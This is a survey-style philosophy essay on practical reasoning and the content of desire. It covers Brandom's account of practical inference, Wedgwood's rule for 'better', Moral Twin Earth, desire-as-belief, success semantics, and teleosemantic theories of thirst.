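Brandom builds on Sellars's comparison by treating a belief as a commitment to something's being true and an intention as a commitment to making something true. Others can ask for a person's reasons for either. Nora doesn't owe it to anyone to open her umbrella and can change her mind without penalty, so her intention isn't a promise. But as long as she intends to open it, she is committed to taking the necessary means and to not doing anything incompatible with it. She can also form this intention without a good reason, just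 as she can believe something without good evidence.

### Three inferences with no desire in them

Brandom puts the umbrella beside two other examples:

- Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella.
- I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie.
- Repeating the gossip would harm someone to no purpose, so I shall not repeat it.

Donald Davidson, who explained actions by pairing a belief with a desire or other pro-attitude, would say that each inference leaves out a premise. The missing premises might be that I want to stay dry, that bank employees have to wear neckties, and that it is wrong to harm people to no purpose. Stricter followers of David Hume would say that even with these premises, the necktie and gossip inferences still lack a desire to do what is required or right.

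Brandom replies that an inference can be good because of what its ordinary words mean, a point Sellars had made about beliefs. "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" is good as it stands. Adding the premise "if Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, then Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" would only make explicit that the inference was already good. Brandom thinks "it is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" is complete in the same way as "it is raining, so the streets will be wet".

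The obvious objection is that the umbrella inference fails for someone who doesn't want to stay dry. Brandom answers that it fails for someone who wants to get wet, but that this doesn't make the desire to stay dry a hidden premise. That would follow only if adding premises could never make a good inference fail, and most everyday inferences are non-monotonic, which means that added premises can do this. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light. If it is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't. If it is inside a Faraday cage as well, it will, and if someone has also pumped the oxygen out of the room, it won't. Nobody thinks that the original inference had a hidden premise about oxygen.

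This works better for people who want to get wet than for people who don't care. Someone who is indifferent to the rain has no contrary desire to spoil the inference, but they still seem to have no reason to open an umbrella. Brandom's best answer comes from his account of preference. Anyone who accepts the umbrella inference as good for Nora will also accept inferences that end in her standing under an awning or staying in the car, when only that would keep her dry. Anyone who accepts this whole pattern as good for her thereby treats her as preferring to stay dry. When she says "I prefer to stay dry", she puts the pattern into words, just as someone who says "if Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, then Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" puts an inference about geography into words. An indifferent person doesn't have this preference, so the inference isn't good for them even though they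 have no contrary desire.

The necktie inference, by contrast, is good for anyone who works at the bank, even an employee who hasn't noticed that they have a reason to wear a necktie. Its being good also doesn't make similar inferences good, since the rule about neckties doesn't require anyone to comb their hair. The gossip inference is good for everyone, whatever they want and wherever they work. Brandom thinks Humeans mistakenly treat all reasons like the one in the umbrella inference, and Kantians mistakenly treat them all like the one in the gossip inference.

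### What it would take to have a goal

Brandom's account is about what people are committed to, and he applies it only to creatures that can give and ask for reasons, which excludes rats. But it suggests a broader account in terms of dispositions, on which having G as a goal is being disposed to pass from "doing A would bring about G" to doing A, other things equal. That step would be constitutive of having the goal, just as inferring P from "P and Q" is constitutive of having the concept "and". An agent with no tendency to take any means to G would not have G as a goal, even if it said it did.

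The phrase "other things equal" has to cover cases in which the agent has already chosen another means, since Nora won't open her umbrella, stand under the awning and sit in the car all at once. The step is constitutive of having G as a goal, not of having the concept G. Gene Kelly knows what it is to be dry as well as Nora does, and both of them can think about dryness without having it as a goal.

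The pattern can still show a good deal about what Nora wants. When she opens her umbrella, she might want to stay dry or she might just like holding an open umbrella. If she would also stand under the awning or stay in the car, staying dry is the better answer, because all three actions would keep her dry. Similarly, if she would accept a cup of tea to drink but not one to keep on a shelf, she probably wants to drink it. But both tests rely on her beliefs about what her actions would do, and those beliefs must already be about dryness or tea. A defender of the attitude-only answer can therefore accept the account as a way of finding out which sentence is in Nora's desire box.

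The account also covers goals that aren't desires in the everyday sense. A bank employee who hates neckties but searches every drawer for one has the goal of wearing a necktie, even if the only reason is the bank's rule.

Weakness of will is the most obvious problem for the account. A smoker who thinks "throwing away this pack would make me healthier" and keeps the pack has failed to move from the thought to the action. Brandom distinguishes "I should stop" from "I shall stop". When people think "I should", they attribute a commitment to themselves, much as they might attribute one to somebody else, and this need not move them to act. "I shall" expresses the kind of commitment that leads competent agents to act. On the dispositional account, a smoker who keeps the pack but buys nicotine gum and avoids smoky bars probably still has health as a goal. If the smoker wouldn't take even the easiest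 step toward health, it seems to be something they think they ought to pursue and not a goal they have.

Listlessness is different because there may be no rival temptation. Someone in a very low mood might know that a walk would help, want to feel better, and still stay on the sofa. A defender of the account can say that the mood blocks the disposition, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. This is more plausible if the mood also affects most of the person's other goals, and if they start going for walks again when it lifts. Without such independent evidence, "other things equal" could be used to excuse any failure. Brandom admits that nobody can replace the phrase with a complete list of exceptions, and that a general description of them amounts to saying that the conclusion follows except when it doesn't.

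Competing goals can keep a desire from ever leading to overt action. In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay imagines Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, but is too decent to flirt with her or tell anyone. When he considers a job abroad, he may briefly count being away from her as a reason to refuse, and then recoil from the thought. Finlay argues that desiring something consists in such mental activity, aimed at making it happen, whether or not any action follows. To include Jason, the dispositional account must require only a tendency to count "this would bring about G" in favor of an action. Finlay thinks even a hopeless desire involves looking for a means, if only until the agent remembers that there isn't one. It is hard to believe that Milligan's man, who hopes that a distant substance is H2O, looks for a means even briefly.

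### Whether a desire has to be added

Two people have umbrellas and the same beliefs about the rain, but only one opens hers. A Humean will say that only she wants to stay dry, while Brandom can say that only she endorses a certain pattern of inferences. But if this endorsement lasts, combines with her beliefs about means and leads her to act, it does what Humeans thought a desire did. The Humeans seem right that something besides the shared beliefs must explain why she draws the inference. According to *Desire and value in practical reasoning* (2014), anti-Humeans argue that desires are the wrong sort of thing to be premises, and they could be right about that even though agents need desires.

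There is also a good argument that the desire can't always be a premise. Suppose Nora's belief that only the umbrella will keep her dry can't lead her to act until she adds "I want to stay dry". That is a belief about herself, so she still has only beliefs and still can't act. She could add "I want to do whatever gets me what I want", but that is another belief about herself, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress for ordinary logic in 1895. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. Then it asks for another. At some point a thinker has to draw the conclusion, and an agent has to act, without adding another premise.

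A Humean can avoid this regress by treating the desire as a state that moves Nora, rather than something she reasons from. But Thomas Nagel thought this didn't explain how thirst can make someone put a coin in a slot. Humeans could reply that human minds happen to work this way. Christine Korsgaard objected that we could then imagine a being that worked out the means to its ends and was never moved to take them. Humeans could also say that people have a standing desire to take the means to their ends, but then they would have to explain how that desire leads anyone to put in this particular coin.

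Finlay answers that Korsgaard's being is impossible, because it wouldn't desire its ends. A parent's desire that their children be happy must be motivation to make them happy, since nobody can "do" their children's happiness. To believe that something is a means is to believe that it would help make them happy, so motivation toward the end already includes motivation toward the means. Someone who puts a coin in a vending machine would probably say that they were getting a drink, not pushing a metal disk through a slot.

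Finlay defends Hume and Brandom opposes him, but both treat the step from means to action as part of having the goal. Their agreement is some of the best support for calling the step constitutive. It isn't conclusive, because Finlay assumes, as Nagel and Korsgaard seem to, that desiring something essentially involves being motivated toward it. Strawson challenges that assumption with the Weather Watchers, who are meant to show that a creature can want rain without any disposition to act.

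### Belief before action

Brandom also claims that we can explain how beliefs work in theoretical reasoning without mentioning practical reasoning, but that we can't do the reverse. Practical inferences need beliefs as premises. And to intend to put a ball through a hoop, a person must know what would have to be true for the intention to succeed.

If he is right, people can think that a ball is through a hoop before anyone tries to put it there, and "dry" can have content before anyone tries to stay dry. So practical inference can't be what first gives most concepts their content. A defender of the every-concept answer could reply that the order of explanation doesn't settle what content consists in. A chess teacher can explain how a pawn moves before explaining that it can become a queen, but both rules are part of what makes it a pawn.

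The problem with this reply is that everyone who plays chess follows the same rules for pawns, but people want different things. Nora goes from thinking "this would keep me dry" to opening the umbrella, and Gene Kelly doesn't. If that step were part of the concept "dry", they would mean different things by the word and couldn't disagree about whether the umbrella would keep them dry. So the inferences that make dryness Nora's goal don't seem to be part of her concept of dryness.

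Concepts of an agent's own actions are a likelier exception. When Nora thinks "I shall jump now", she picks out the jump from the point of view of the person making it. Someone who could recognize jumps, but whose thoughts never led to one, arguably couldn't have this thought. Brandom's theory also makes an exception of words like "prefer" and "ought". He thinks these words serve only to express endorsement of patterns of practical inference, so nobody could explain their meaning without mentioning practical reasoning. Ralph Wedgwood's rule for "better" also links its meaning to forming preferences and plans.

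## The concepts "better" and "ought"

If motivational role helps fix the content of any concepts, "better" and "ought" are the most likely candidates. Brandom thinks such words only express endorsement of patterns of practical inference. Ralph Wedgwood agrees that their content comes from practical reasoning, but he thinks they also stand for something in the world, as "green" does. His 2001 account of "better" rests on a single rule.

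### One rule for "better"

Suppose Nora is leaving work in the rain and could take the bus or walk. She decides that, all things considered, taking the bus is a better thing for her to do than walking. According to Wedgwood's rule, accepting that x is a better thing for me to do than y commits me to a conditional intention to do x rather than y. The intention is conditional because Nora may do neither. She can accept a lift from a friend without breaking the rule, as long as she intended to take the bus rather than walk if she did either.

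Wedgwood uses "commits" to mean that if it is rational for Nora to make the judgment, it is also rational for her to have the intention, at least if the question of what to intend comes up. Sinclair explains that Wedgwood thinks this is the only basic rule for the concept. To have the concept, Nora must be disposed to follow the rule, and that disposition can't depend on a separate argument for following the rule. The rule is like the rules for "and", except that it ends in an intention.

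Nothing in the rule mentions staying dry, saving money or anything else that might make one act better than another, so Wedgwood needs a way to get from the rule to what "better" stands for. He starts from Christopher Peacocke's proposal that a concept stands for whatever makes the rules for using it work properly. When a rule leads from one belief to another, working properly means never leading from a truth to a falsehood. Intentions aren't true or false, but Wedgwood thinks they can be correct or incorrect. He therefore looks for a relation that meets two conditions:

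- Validity: if the belief that x is better than y is correct, then it is correct to intend to do x rather than y, and a mistake to intend the reverse.
- Completeness: it is correct to intend to do x rather than y only if the belief that x is better than y is correct.

Suppose "better" stood for costing more. Nora's belief that a taxi was "better" than the bus would then be correct, but intending to take the taxi could still be a mistake, so the rule wouldn't be valid. Suppose instead that "better" stood for being both wiser and cheaper. If Nora has a toothache, it may be correct for her to intend to see a dentist rather than stay at home, even though the dentist isn't cheaper, so the rule wouldn't be complete. Wedgwood concludes that "better" stands for the relation that holds exactly when it is correct to prefer one act to the other, which is being a better thing to do, all things considered.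 This argument depends on there being facts about which intentions are correct, and anyone who doubts that there are such facts will also doubt that the rule picks out a relation at all.

### Sinclair's eight theories

Sinclair sorts theories of moral concepts by whether they include wide roles or only narrow ones, whether they treat the narrow roles as normative, and whether those narrow roles lead only to other beliefs (purely doxastic) or also to desires, preferences or intentions (conative).

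These choices yield eight theories, and Sinclair finds familiar versions of four of them. Cornell realists treat "right" much like "water", as standing for whatever property regulates people's use of the word. Australian realists, such as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, include links to motivation in their analysis of moral concepts. The non-cognitivists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that moral judgments are more like preferences or plans than like beliefs about the world. David Enoch follows Wedgwood but drops the normative reading of the role.

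| Wide roles | Normative | Conative | Defenders | Sinclair's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | None listed | No link to motivation; Moral Twin Earth |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed | Moral Twin Earth |
| Yes | No | No | Cornell realists | No link to motivation; Moral Twin Earth |
| Yes | No | Yes | Australian realists | Moral Twin Earth |
| No | Yes | No | None listed | No link to motivation |
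| No | Yes | Yes | Wedgwood | None to the role, only to Wedgwood's view of reference |
| No | No | No | None listed | No link to motivation |
| No | No | Yes | Blackburn, Gibbard, Enoch | None to the role, only to Enoch's view of reference |

The objection about motivation is that a person who learns that an act is unpleasant can say "So what?" without being irrational, but a person who accepts that it is wrong can't dismiss this so easily. A theory that links "wrong" only to other beliefs has trouble explaining the difference.

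### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth to moral words in 1992. Suppose that on Earth, an act's having the best consequences causes people to call it "right", while on Moral Twin Earth, its conformity to certain duties does. People in both places tend to do what they call right and give it great weight in their decisions, so the word guides action in the same way. Now suppose a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. An Earthling says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it wouldn't.

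If "right" stood for whatever property causes people to use it, the Earthling would mean that the operation has the best consequences, and the Twin Earthling would mean that it goes against a duty. Both could be correct, and they would have nothing to argue about. This is a natural view of "water". If an Earthling says that water contains hydrogen and a Twin Earthling says that it doesn't, they can clear up the matter by using two words. But using two words for "right" wouldn't settle whether the surgeon should operate. Many philosophers therefore think that the two speakers really disagree and must share a concept. They share the word's role in thinking and deciding, so Sinclair concludes that this role, rather than the word's outside causes, gives "right" its content.

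Sinclair thinks the disagreement is between their attitudes. The Earthling favors the operation and the Twin Earthling opposes it, and they can disagree in this way without attributing the same property to anything. He therefore thinks a conative role supports non-cognitivism. He grants that "better" is true of better things, but only in the undemanding sense in which any meaningful predicate is true of the things it applies to.

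Wedgwood wants the conceptual role of "better" to determine its content, and Sinclair presents him with a dilemma. If the narrow role alone fixes what "better" stands for, then someone could master the concept without being sensitive to any feature of the world. A person who tossed a coin to decide which act was better, and then formed the matching intention, would be following the rule for "better". That would be odd for a concept that stands for a real relation between acts. If something besides the role fixes the reference, then two concepts could have the same rule although only one of them stood for anything, so the role wouldn't determine content.

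The dilemma is a problem for theories that rely on the practical role alone. Chrisman describes how cognitivists, who think moral judgments represent the world, can accept a practical role too. Part of the role of "wrong" could be to commit people to avoiding what they call wrong, while the role as a whole determines which property the word stands for. So a link to motivation doesn't by itself make non-cognitivism true.

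### Whether a shared role gives a shared reference

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) tries to show how people on both planets could be thinking about the same property. His explanation depends on the view that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most responsive to reasons. For concreteness, he assumes that an act is wrong if it violates Kant's categorical imperative, which rules out acting on a principle that one couldn't will everyone to follow. He also assumes that the role of "wrong" is to control blame. If a concept W has this role, judging an act to be W makes a person blame whoever did it, unless there is an excuse, and judging that it isn't W prevents that blame.

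Sally judges that Harry's cheating on his exams was W, and she blames him for it. She judges that his tactical voting wasn't W, and she doesn't blame him for that. Williams compares several things that W might stand for:

- If W stood for failing to produce the most pleasure, Sally would be blaming Harry for something that, on Williams's assumption about wrongness, doesn't deserve blame in itself.
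- If W stood for deceiving people out of self-interest, it would make sense to blame Harry for cheating. But judging that his voting wasn't deceptive would be a poor reason to let him off, since an act can be wrong in other ways.
- If W stands for wrongness, it makes sense both that she blames him for cheating and that she doesn't blame him for his vote.

Sally might be a utilitarian who thinks that wrong acts are those that fail to produce the most pleasure. On Williams's account, she would still be thinking about wrongness but would be mistaken about what it is. The explanation also works if utilitarianism is true and the Kantians are mistaken. Either way, the two communities are thinking about the same property.

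Williams allows for exceptions, in which a concept controls blame in the usual way but doesn't determinately stand for wrongness. Suzy's concept W is an example. She also blames people for what she judges to be W, but she passes directly from "this doesn't produce the most pleasure" to "this is W", with no theory behind the step. Sally makes the same step only because she thought about cases, argued with people she trusts and came to accept a theory, which she could give up. Williams's reason is that Suzy's step is unreasonable if W stands for wrongness, and her blame is unreasonable if W stands for failing to produce the most pleasure.

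Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, doubt that a rule about blame gives a word any reference. Suppose people introduce the word "B", and their only rule for it is to blame someone for an act if they judge the act to be B and not to blame them if they judge that it isn't. "B" might work like "yuck". When Billy says that spinach is yuck and his father says that it isn't, they can express opposite attitudes without attributing a property to spinach.

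The Schroeters think that a word purports to stand for something when people use it to keep track of things. They gather information under the word, use it to classify new cases, and try to remove any inconsistencies they find. People do all this with "right", but the way they classify acts can conflict with the word's role in guiding action. The Schroeters imagine four people with a word that guides them all as "right" guides us. Anne applies it to selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying one's current whims and Doug to eating pizza, and each person's neighbors agree with him or her. Doug might insist that all four are really talking about eating pizza. The others would find this arbitrary, but Doug could say the same if Anne insisted that they were all talking about charity.

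Williams could reply that only one interpretation makes sense of how the word guides them. But this reply gives the word's role in action priority over how they classify acts, and Williams himself sees no principled basis for that priority in Suzy's case. His explanation works best for people like Sally, whose opinions about what is wrong come from ordinary moral argument, and is much less convincing for Doug.

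Inquiry may even be part of the role of "ought". McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, imagines a community that acts on its "ought" judgments but thinks it makes no more sense to deliberate about what one ought to do than about whether a sensation hurts. It is doubtful that these people have the concept "ought". Some realists also hope that reality itself favors some ways of acting, but McPherson argues that fixing reference by role wouldn't show this. A logical word could follow the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterward. Its role might fully settle its meaning, but nobody would think that reality favored using it. The practical role of "right" and "ought" therefore seems to be part of their content, but what they stand for, if anything, probably also depends on how people investigate it.

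### People who feel no pull

Some people judge that an act is right but feel no motivation to do it, perhaps because they are too tired or depressed to care. Others, whom philosophers call amoralists, seem to know what is right but never to care about it. If a link to motivation is part of the concept "right", it is hard to see how amoralists could have the concept.

Chrisman points out that judging one ought to do something might dispose a person to do it, or might only commit them to doing it. Someone who ignores a commitment still has it, so Wedgwood's rule allows for lapses. But Wedgwood also requires a general disposition to follow the rule, and a lifelong amoralist seems to lack one.

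In *Are all normative judgements desire-like?*, Gregory suggests that these judgments have a power to motivate, which they don't always exercise. But Gregory thinks some judgments lack even this power. Jane can judge that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present without being inclined to do anything about it. If she does help him, it is because she also thinks she ought to help other people do their duty. This is a good objection to the view that every "ought" judgment is a desire, but it doesn't affect Wedgwood's rule, which applies only to what is better for me to do. Jane's judgment about Jeff can contain the same concept that guides her when she thinks about herself.

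Amoralists are also easier to understand if "ought" has more than one sense. In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (2017), McPherson describes someone who concludes that morality requires them to stay and help, but that self-interest favors taking the money and running. They then ask what they ought to do. They can't be asking what they morally ought to do, or what would be best for them, since they think they already know. McPherson thinks people use this third "ought" when they want to choose in a way that isn't arbitrary, as tossing a coin would be. An amoralist who says "I morally ought to help, but so what?" hasn't yet said what they ought to do in this sense. So they aren't a counterexample to a link between this "ought" and action, although they remain a problem for anyone who builds such a link into "morally right".

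Someone can ignore the third "ought" too. McPherson describes a person who judges that they ought to go to bed, but shrugs and keeps surfing the internet. But a person who never responded to such judgments would seem impaired, much like someone who always ignored the evidence when forming beliefs. McPherson also discusses an example from Matti Eklund, in which a community introduces the word "thgir" for whatever property our word "right" stands for, but never uses it in deciding what to do. "Thgir" doesn't seem to express the concept "right", even though both words stand for the same property. This example is some of the best evidence that practical role contributes to content. It isn't decisive, because these people might also differ from us in finding out what is thgir by asking us.

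### Wanting something and believing it good

If judging that I ought to do something can move me to do it, perhaps wanting something is believing that it would be good. This theory, called desire-as-belief, would make motivation part of the role of the concept "good" and remove the need for a separate attitude of wanting. Gregory points out that it can explain Jane's indifference to Jeff's duty, because it treats only some normative judgments as desires.

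Lewis aimed his 1988 proof at the simplest version of this theory, on which the strength of Nora's desire for A, that she drinks the water, always equals her probability for G, that drinking it would be good. He also assumed Invariance, that learning A doesn't change how strongly she desires A. Together these imply that P(G|A) = P(G). But if she starts out giving A and G each some probability, without being certain that at least one of them is true, the equation fails once she learns only that A or G is true. Since most people's beliefs are like this, one of the two assumptions must be false, and Lewis rejected desire-as-belief.

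In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false. It conflicts with the standard form of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. On Jeffrey's usual scale, anything a person is certain of has a desirability of zero. Suppose that drinking is worth 10 to Nora, not drinking is worth 0, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She expects 5 on average, so the news that she will drink would be worth 5. Once she is certain that she will drink, she expects 10, so hearing the news again would be worth 0. Learning A has therefore reduced the desirability of A from 5 to 0.

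A defender of Lewis could instead use a fixed scale, on which drinking is worth 10 both before and after Nora learns that she will drink, so invariance holds. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the strength of a desire measures how good an outcome would be or how much better it would be than what the person expects.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that the simplest version of desire-as-belief, on which things can only be good or not good, fails even if we reject Invariance. One difficulty is that the desirability of not drinking is –5 on Jeffrey's scale, and probabilities can't be negative. They find that a theory with many levels of goodness can be consistent, provided that the contents of claims about goodness aren't fixed. These contents might vary if "good" meant something like "better than I now expect". Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out every version of desire-as-belief.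 But even if one of the remaining versions is true, it gives "water" no practical role, because Nora's desire would be a belief that drinking water is good, and "good" would supply the motivation.

### From "better" to "cheese"

Moral Twin Earth has no convincing counterpart for words like "cheese". Two communities might both seek out what they call "cheese", save up for it and serve it to guests, though one uses the word for cheddar and brie and the other for dried fish. If a visitor from the first community says dried fish isn't cheese and the hosts say it is, they don't deeply disagree about what cheese is. They use the same word for different foods, even though it guides their actions in the same way.

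The Schroeters make a similar point with a glutton whose life revolves around pizza. Judging that something is pizza motivates him to pursue it as reliably as any moral judgment motivates a saint, but by "pizza" he still means flat bread with tomato sauce, cheese and other toppings. If he lost his appetite, he would go on calling the same things pizza, just as people who love cheese and people who hate it can agree about which things are cheese. By contrast, someone on Moral Twin Earth whose priorities changed might well start calling different acts right.

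## Thirst and what satisfies it

Motivation might contribute to the content of thirst even if it adds nothing to the content of a word like "pizza". Babies and animals get thirsty without any word for water, and probably without any practical reasoning. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, classes thirst as a basic desire, which people don't decide to have and which can persist even when they judge that they have no reason to act on it. If a thirsty baby has too few concepts for them to explain what it wants, the explanation might lie in what thirst makes it do and what ends the thirst.

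### From successful action to true belief

In 1927, Frank Ramsey gave the example of a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. He held that the chicken's state is a belief that these caterpillars are poisonous because its behavior is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) stresses that Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs and excluded those that people put into words. Jamie Whyte extended Ramsey's account to all beliefs in 1990, and philosophers call the resulting theory success semantics.

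According to Whyte, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfill the desires behind them. Suppose Nora has a belief about the glass on the table. When she wants water, the belief leads her to drink from the glass, and when she wants to put out a match, it leads her to drop the match in. Lemonade would put out the match but wouldn't give her the water she wants. Water would do both, so she believes that there is water in the glass.

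Each action also depends on her other beliefs, such as where the table is. The usual reply is that every belief contributes to many actions, in combination with different beliefs each time, so we can work out all the truth conditions together, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. But a person can fail even when all the relevant beliefs are true. In Nanay's example, the cookies are in the cupboard, as the person believes, but someone has locked it. Whyte answers that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that people can act without such a belief, as long as they don't expect an obstacle. And if we define this belief as whatever further belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition. Nanay therefore applies the theory only to the states that directly guide movement, while Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, requires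 only that true beliefs make success more likely.

A more serious problem is that Whyte has explained what Nora believes by assuming what she wants, since success means getting what one wants. He can add that a desire is for whatever would result from acting on it if the agent's beliefs were true, but this assumes what she believes. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, compares relying on these two principles alone to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose we swap water and sand in our description of Nora, so that she wants to swallow sand and believes that the glass contains it. If that belief were true, emptying the glass into her mouth would get her sand, so the swapped description fits both principles as well as the ordinary one does. To rule it out, Whyte needs some desires whose content doesn't depend on the content of any belief.

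### What makes thirst go away

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell proposed that a desire is for whatever puts an end to the behavior it causes. A thirsty animal moves about until it drinks and then settles down, so it wanted to drink. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, Russell would have to say that he had wanted the punch. According to Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against William James. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, explains that Wittgenstein thought the link between a desire and its content was conceptual. On this view, a desire for an apple is a desire that only an apple would fulfill, so nobody has to wait and see what ends the desire to know what it is for.

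Whyte revived Russell's idea in 1991 with an extra condition. On his account, a basic desire is for an outcome that would make the desire go away and would also make the agent more likely to repeat what led to it when the desire returned. Nora would go back to a fountain that had quenched her thirst, but not to someone who had ended it by punching her. Since the account concerns what would happen, Nora doesn't need to have learned anything yet. Once we know what her thirst is for, we can work out what some of her beliefs are about, and from those beliefs what her other desires are for.

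Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states the account more exactly. A desire D is for an outcome G if D causes an action, the action causes G, G causes D to end, and this ending makes D more likely to cause the same action in future. So thirst can't be a desire for the end of thirst, because the end of thirst doesn't cause itself. But water touches Nora's tongue and goes down her throat after she lifts the glass and before her thirst ends, and the account doesn't settle which of these two outcomes she wants.

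Whyte saw that a good imitation can also make a desire go away. People who want real cherries but unknowingly eat fake ones stop wanting cherries and go back to the same shop next time. He therefore counted an outcome as satisfying a desire only if it would still have these effects however much the person's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't tell what would improve perception without already knowing what the person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks we could define better perception neutrally, as the ability to tell more things apart. But being able to see microscopic events has nothing to do with wanting cherries, and a keener palate might change what the person wants.

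Suppose Nora takes a pill that she knows contains no water, and it stops her feeling thirsty. The relief makes her more likely to take the pill next time, so the pill meets both of Whyte's conditions. Better perception wouldn't change this, because she wasn't mistaken about what she took. Whyte seems forced to say that her thirst was a desire for either water or the pill. He could reply that the pill fulfilled a different desire, to stop feeling thirsty. Shojaeenejad makes a similar reply about someone who watches disgusting videos to get rid of late-night hunger. But to know which desire the relief rewarded, we would already have to know what each desire was for, which is what the account was meant to explain.

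Boredom raises the same difficulty. Suppose Nora wants to finish a jigsaw puzzle, but gets bored and puts it away. Her desire is gone, and the relief may make her quicker to put away the next puzzle, but putting the puzzle away didn't satisfy her desire to finish it. Chandler's example of an ambition that dies after a lifetime of failure is easier for Whyte to handle, since failure rarely encourages people to repeat what they did.

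Shojaeenejad keeps Whyte's conditions but applies them to simpler desires, such as a desire for the taste of cherries. Fake cherries with the right taste fulfill that desire. The thirsty baby would then want something like the feeling of drinking, and would want water only after learning that it produces that feeling. This deals with imitations but not the pill, which still ends the thirst and encourages the baby's parents, if not the baby, to use it again. The pill would meet both conditions for an older child who took it without help.

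### What thirst is for

Papineau thinks that we can't work out what a desire is for from a list of its effects, even if the list includes effects far outside the body, because every action has unintended results. Drinking also wets Nora's chin and leaves a dirty glass. To pick out the right effect, he asks why people have the desire. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its purpose is to pump blood, because animals have hearts today as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. Similarly, a desire is for the effect that led natural selection, or an individual's own learning, to favor that desire.

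This makes the pill easy to deal with. Natural selection favored thirst because thirsty animals drank. It can't have favored thirst for getting rid of thirst, since an animal that never got thirsty would have had none to get rid of. Papineau can also accept that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that people may stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox with the sour grapes. Nora's boredom with her puzzle is no harder to deal with, because a desire can end without serving its purpose.

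But drinking helped those animals only because it replaced lost water, which kept them alive to have young. Why, then, isn't thirst a desire for descendants? Papineau answers that a desire is for the result it makes people pursue whether or not they think that result will lead to anything else. People go on wanting chocolate after they accept that it won't help them to reproduce. If a doctor told Nora that a drip had given her all the water she needed, and her thirst persisted anyway, she would still want to drink. So her thirst is a desire to drink, even though selection favored it partly for the effects of drinking. On this account, the history of Nora's ancestors narrows down what her thirst could be a desire for. Its present motivational role, meaning what it would make her do given various beliefs, then determines which of those things she desires.

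Papineau also describes a woman who keeps wanting to go to a certain spot in a park without knowing why. Her desire might be for the flowers or for the restful atmosphere, and her thoughts and behavior may not settle which. On his theory there is still an answer, which depends on which of these effects kept the desire going.

His main evidence is that desires for ice cream probably take different physical forms in different people's brains, but all tend to lead to getting ice cream. He thinks this would be an incredible coincidence unless evolution or learning had selected them for that result. This is a good reason to believe that selection happened, but a weaker reason to think that selection itself gives desires their content. Selection may have worked by giving desires a role, and their content may come from that role.

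Ruth Millikan has a similar theory, with a definition of function that also covers new desires. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did F. It can also get this function from the device that made it, if that device has the function of doing F and normally does F by making things of this kind. A desire for a drink invented last week could therefore get its function from the mechanism that forms desires, even though nobody's ancestors had that desire.

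In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses the distinction between the shopper's list and the detective's list to introduce a third possibility, a state that describes and directs at once. The name comes from Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls are a natural example. Papineau explains in a later essay, *Teleosemantics*, that monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. The leopard call could both report a leopard and direct the monkeys to climb.

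A simple animal's thirst might likewise both represent that its body is short of water and direct it to drink. If so, the thirst's motivational role supplies part of its content, and the animal has no separate belief and desire that could share a concept. Nora does have separate ones, since she can use the same belief about water to quench her thirst or put out a match. Millikan thinks that only animals capable of practical inference can have purely descriptive or purely directive states, because facts and goals are useless without each other. But Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the core of her theory implies that every representation is both descriptive and directive. If that is right, function alone can't distinguish Nora's beliefs from her desires, and the distinction would have to depend on how they combine in her reasoning.

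### Reward as a source of content

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske relies on what an individual has learned, not on the history of its species. Suppose a thirsty rat gets water if it presses a bar while a light is on. Some state in its brain already responds to the light. After many rewards, that state starts to cause pressing, and Dretske would say that learning has recruited it to do so because it indicates the light. Water works as a reward only when the rat is thirsty, and for Dretske this is why thirst is a desire for water.

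A drug that the rat has never taken can't explain why it learned to press the bar, so the rat wasn't pressing to get the drug, even if the drug would end its thirst. Boredom might also stop the rat pressing without being the reward it had been working for. Water and relief from thirst are harder to separate, because both followed every successful press. An experimenter could put water straight into the rat's stomach to see which one it would work for, but that would show what rewards the rat in new circumstances, and the rat may never have had one without the other before. Shojaeenejad notes that Dretske also seems to appeal to what would have reinforced the behavior when he needs to make content more definite, which brings him closer to Whyte.

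Papineau objects to explaining desires by reinforcement because people often get what they want without being reinforced. After years of buying chocolate at the corner shop, he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. Whyte could reply that reinforcement only has to make him readier to go there when he wants chocolate. But Nora's thousandth drink from the kitchen tap still gives her what she wants, without making her any readier to use the tap. This is less of a problem for Dretske, whose account requires only that rewards shaped her behavior in the past.

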